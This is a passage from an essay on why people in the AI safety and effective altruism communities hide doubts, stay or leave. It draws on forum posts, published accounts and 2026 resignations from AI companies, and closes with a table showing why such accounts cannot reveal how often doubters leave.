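The argument that discussion speeds up AI is unusually effective at keeping doubters quiet because it can work on people who only partly believe it. Ines still thinks there is a 1% chance of catastrophe. If she thought a public post could raise that chance even slightly, she might decide it wasn't worth the risk. A questionnaire about her attachment to the community wouldn't detect that she was staying silent because she still partly believed in the danger.

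Taylor also had social reasons for her silence. She spent most of her free time with people in the community, and one of her most important friends was a housemate. She and others had grown distant from old friends and family, who didn't understand why the work mattered so much. She feared that people would think she was crazy, and she didn't want to harm former colleagues she cared about. In October 2017, she had a psychotic break and spent several weeks in a hospital and a halfway house. She describes some of her fears from that period, such as being assassinated, as paranoid. Because her silence had so many possible causes, we can't tell from her account how much of it was due to attachment.

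Taylor published her account soon after Zoe Curzi published one about her time at Leverage, another ambitious Bay Area group. LessWrong readers had received Curzi's account well, and Taylor says this made it easier to publish her own. Hirschman thought people fleeing East Germany had encouraged others to protest in roughly the same way, though Curzi encouraged Taylor by publishing an account after leaving Leverage.

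### How readers received her account

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, replied that Taylor had left out important context. He blamed her breakdown and several other people's mainly on a group around a former head of MIRI who had become a critic of the institute. Alexander later added that the man disputed this and that they were still trying to establish what had happened.

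Taylor's post had a score above 200 before Alexander commented on it. By the time she wrote *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), a follow-up two months later, the post's score had fallen to 61, while his comment stood at 382. She took this to mean readers thought he had discredited her. But his comment was mostly about the causes of the breakdowns, so readers might have accepted it and still believed what she wrote about secrecy. Even so, someone considering a similar post would have noticed how far her score fell.

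Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, was reluctant to reply because people might conclude that they couldn't criticise a former employer without the employer arguing back. He wrote that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but that she had misunderstood some conversations with him. For example, she recalled him saying that "we" must carry out a particular plan. He said that by "we" he had meant humanity, not MIRI, and that he had never been especially confident in the plan.

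Other insiders in the same discussion disagreed about what CFAR was like. A pseudonymous writer claimed that the longer people stayed there, the more cut off they felt from friends and family, and that staff looked down on outsiders as "normies". Another person replied that this matched "zero percent" of their own experience. Both could be honest, since two people can have very different social lives at the same organisation. A researcher who had found only one of these accounts would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other person's experience.

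### Doubts that are hard to say aloud

Some people can't explain their views even though they aren't hiding them. *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, by a data scientist, describes a 2022 meeting with two other effective altruists, one of whom was about to start a fellowship in AI governance. The data scientist asked why people believed it was possible to build safe AI at all. A friend took the question to mean that the data scientist thought AI would destroy humanity within decades and nothing could be done. The data scientist didn't think this, but didn't know how to explain their actual view "to my friends, or to anyone". The next day, they texted the friend that they still felt weird, and that it wasn't ordinary disagreement.

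The friend had heard a half-formed question and taken it for the closest opinion they already knew. This could easily happen to Ines when she first has doubts. She might say that the tests seem a bit pointless, and a colleague might agree that they are far too weak to prevent disaster. Both would go back to work believing they had understood each other.

Other people know what they think but don't want to hurt the listener. A commenter on Taylor's post described arguing with a committed effective altruist who had chosen his job to maximise his donations. The commenter began to feel almost bad after realising that arguing meant questioning the man's entire life.

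In this case, the listener's identity discouraged the doubter from speaking. Ines might feel no attachment to effective altruism and still keep quiet because her housemates are strongly attached to it. Researchers who measured only her identification would find it weak and might conclude that identity had no effect on her silence, so they would need to question the housemates too.

Doubt may also develop too gradually to date. Another commenter in that discussion thought that staff at organisations like CFAR often arrive expecting to do something real, then slowly come to treat the mission as something everyone says they believe in. If Ines had lost her belief this way, she couldn't say how long she had stayed after losing it.

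### Sceptics with an audience

Open scepticism about AI risk could be popular on the Effective Altruism Forum. In July 2022, a member's post giving reasons for hesitating over high estimates of near-term AI risk earned 216 points. The forecaster Nuño Sempere published a sceptical essay in January 2023. Even an experienced member of the field can fear being left out, so such approval could matter a lot to someone deciding whether to post.

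*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments convincing* is a public account of losing the belief that AI is the greatest threat to humanity. The writer had held that belief for about a decade, having adopted it "almost by default" from rationalists and effective altruists. The physicist David Deutsch's work on knowledge and creativity gradually persuaded them that the usual case for AI risk rests on a mistaken philosophy. Their change of mind is much closer to Ines's loss of belief than anything in Taylor's or Habryka's account.

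Praise on a forum doesn't show how a director or housemate would react. A sceptic who received 216 points could still face awkwardness at work, because the points come from strangers, who lose nothing by rewarding an interesting post.

### People who considered leaving, or left

One commenter on the forum described spending several months deciding whether to leave AI safety. They had begun to doubt that anyone could predict the work's longer-term effects. They cited Open Philanthropy's funding of OpenAI, which had seemed a way to make AI safer but might have done the opposite. This doubt caused what they called "a small identity crisis", because they were unsure why they should try to do good if nobody could foresee the results.

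They decided to stay because they thought human-level AI would arrive anyway, and if they left, the people deciding how to handle it would on average care less about humanity. They thought even a 1% chance that someone could find a useful strategy made it worth looking for one.

This may be a good argument, but it means very little could ever persuade the commenter to leave. If a 1% chance of finding a useful strategy is enough, it is unclear why 0.1% wouldn't be. Hirschman saw the same problem with officials who stayed to prevent the worst. The commenter mentions identity, which may have influenced them, but the argument for staying might also have persuaded someone with no attachment to AI safety.

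*I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) recounts the writer's four-year attempt to become an alignment researcher. People had treated the writer well, and the full title continues "you better stay". The post became the writer's most popular article on LessWrong. A community can easily welcome a farewell like this because it doesn't give other members a reason to leave.

Readers responded differently to a post by someone who had worked on AI safety for years and left partly to focus on ending suffering through contemplative practice. The writer argued that AI safety work deserved priority only if people's efforts really changed the odds of catastrophe, and doubted that those efforts did. The post had a score of −8 and no comments when the page was saved. Readers may have disliked the claim that a person can permanently end their own suffering, so the score is poor evidence of how they respond to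 doubts about AI safety work.

*Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* is by someone who once thought AI safety work would suit them but changed their mind. It argues that people overestimate small risks partly because they think in percentages. Writing a probability with thirty zeros after the decimal point seems absurd, so people settle on something like a fraction of a percent. By this reasoning, even Ines's 1% could be partly a result of how people write numbers. But the writer roughly estimated that AI safety work had less than a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of being effective, and no argument about a future technology could justify anywhere near that much certainty.

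One member of both communities concluded that most people there wanted money and power above all. They left the group chats and ended many friendships of the kind Ines is afraid of losing. They reported feeling better afterward, with less tense shoulders and hands that no longer shook. They still thought that AI turning against people was a very serious risk, but the community's company no longer gave them a reason to stay.

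### Resignations in 2026

The people whose resignations made the news in 2026 thought AI companies were being too careless. Jacob Coxon announced on 9 September that he was leaving Anthropic. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that he was concerned AI could cause human extinction. Huamani (2026) writes in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon thought neither Anthropic nor its competitors were developing AI responsibly.

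Two researchers, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI, resigned in the same week in February. Sharma had led Anthropic's safeguards research team. According to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*, he was worried about a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one, and wanted to study poetry. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Hitzig left over OpenAI's plans to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and described a "slow realization" that the company had stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer.

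These people didn't doubt the danger. Hitzig objected to her employer's conduct, and Coxon had the same basic fear as many people in AI safety. He could resign without telling friends in the field that their work was unnecessary, and if anything he gave them another reason to think it mattered. Ines's letter would have the opposite effect, which may be one reason letters like hers are so hard to find.

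Employees can also criticise their companies without resigning. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a public letter and kept their jobs. The 2025 estimate put the whole AI safety field at about the same size, though nothing suggests that the two groups are the same. Signing with a thousand others is much safer than posting alone because a company can hardly single everyone out, but an employee who thinks she is the only doubter doesn't have that protection.

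News coverage makes departures accompanied by warnings look more typical than they are. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) considered Coxon's announcement fairly ordinary. Others had given similar warnings for years, and hardly anyone outside their community had noticed. He attributed the greater attention to Coxon to a year of alarming AI news, which had made the public more willing to listen, and to fear's hold on people's attention. A researcher who left because she had become less worried would have had little chance of attracting such wide attention.

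Coverage also includes little about people who leave one employer for another. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* focuses on Sharma, who planned to write poetry, and names only in passing three other people who had recently left Anthropic and seemed to be staying in or around the AI industry.

### Why these accounts can't give a rate

Suppose that a reader finds ten public accounts by doubters in AI safety, five from people who left their jobs and five from people who stayed. It would be tempting to conclude that half of doubters leave. But the same ten accounts could come from very different fields:

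| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Doubters who left the job | 10 | 50 |
| Doubters who stayed | 90 | 50 |
| Leavers who wrote about it | 5 | 5 |
| Stayers who wrote about it | 5 | 5 |
| Share who really left | 10% | 50% |

More accounts wouldn't solve this unless the reader also knew how likely each kind of doubter was to write one. That is especially hard to know for people who had doubts but stayed and never wrote about them. Taylor published her account only after she had left, and she might not have written it if Curzi hadn't published hers.

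The accounts also rarely include the time between doubting and leaving, which is the most important detail for a test of loyalty. Taylor's disagreements seem to have lasted some months before she left. The commenter with the identity crisis gives a period of "multiple months" but didn't leave. Hitzig's realisation was slow, but it's unclear whether it took weeks or years.

People who explain why they left may have worked out the reason afterwards. One woman quit her job at an effective altruist organisation in the month FTX collapsed. She felt burned out and disillusioned at the time, and for years she felt guilty and thought she had left just to be happier. Then a friend suggested that someone who takes the danger of AI seriously might do best to stop working on AI at all. She decided she had been trying to say this all along. She may be right, but she might have adopted the idea because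 it let her stop feeling guilty. A reader pointed out that she could leave to be happier without effective altruism being wrong.

Outsiders also struggle to identify motives for leaving. Sharma wrote that he wanted to set aside "the structures that have held me these past years", which might mean his employer, his friends or a busy schedule. PC Gamer's writer wondered, half joking, whether Sharma's shares in the company had just vested.

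Habryka also distrusted his own motives. He thought some of his gloom might come from feeling alienated as his social world became larger and more professional, and that people in that position often invent elaborate reasons for preferring the old days. But he had written down many of his doubts in October 2022, before FTX collapsed, so he can't have invented those to explain his reaction to the scandal. Few doubters seem to have published anything they wrote before they decided what to do. Dated notes would be better evidence than almost any farewell post if someone like Ines started them when her estimate was still 15% and continued until she left or decided to stay.
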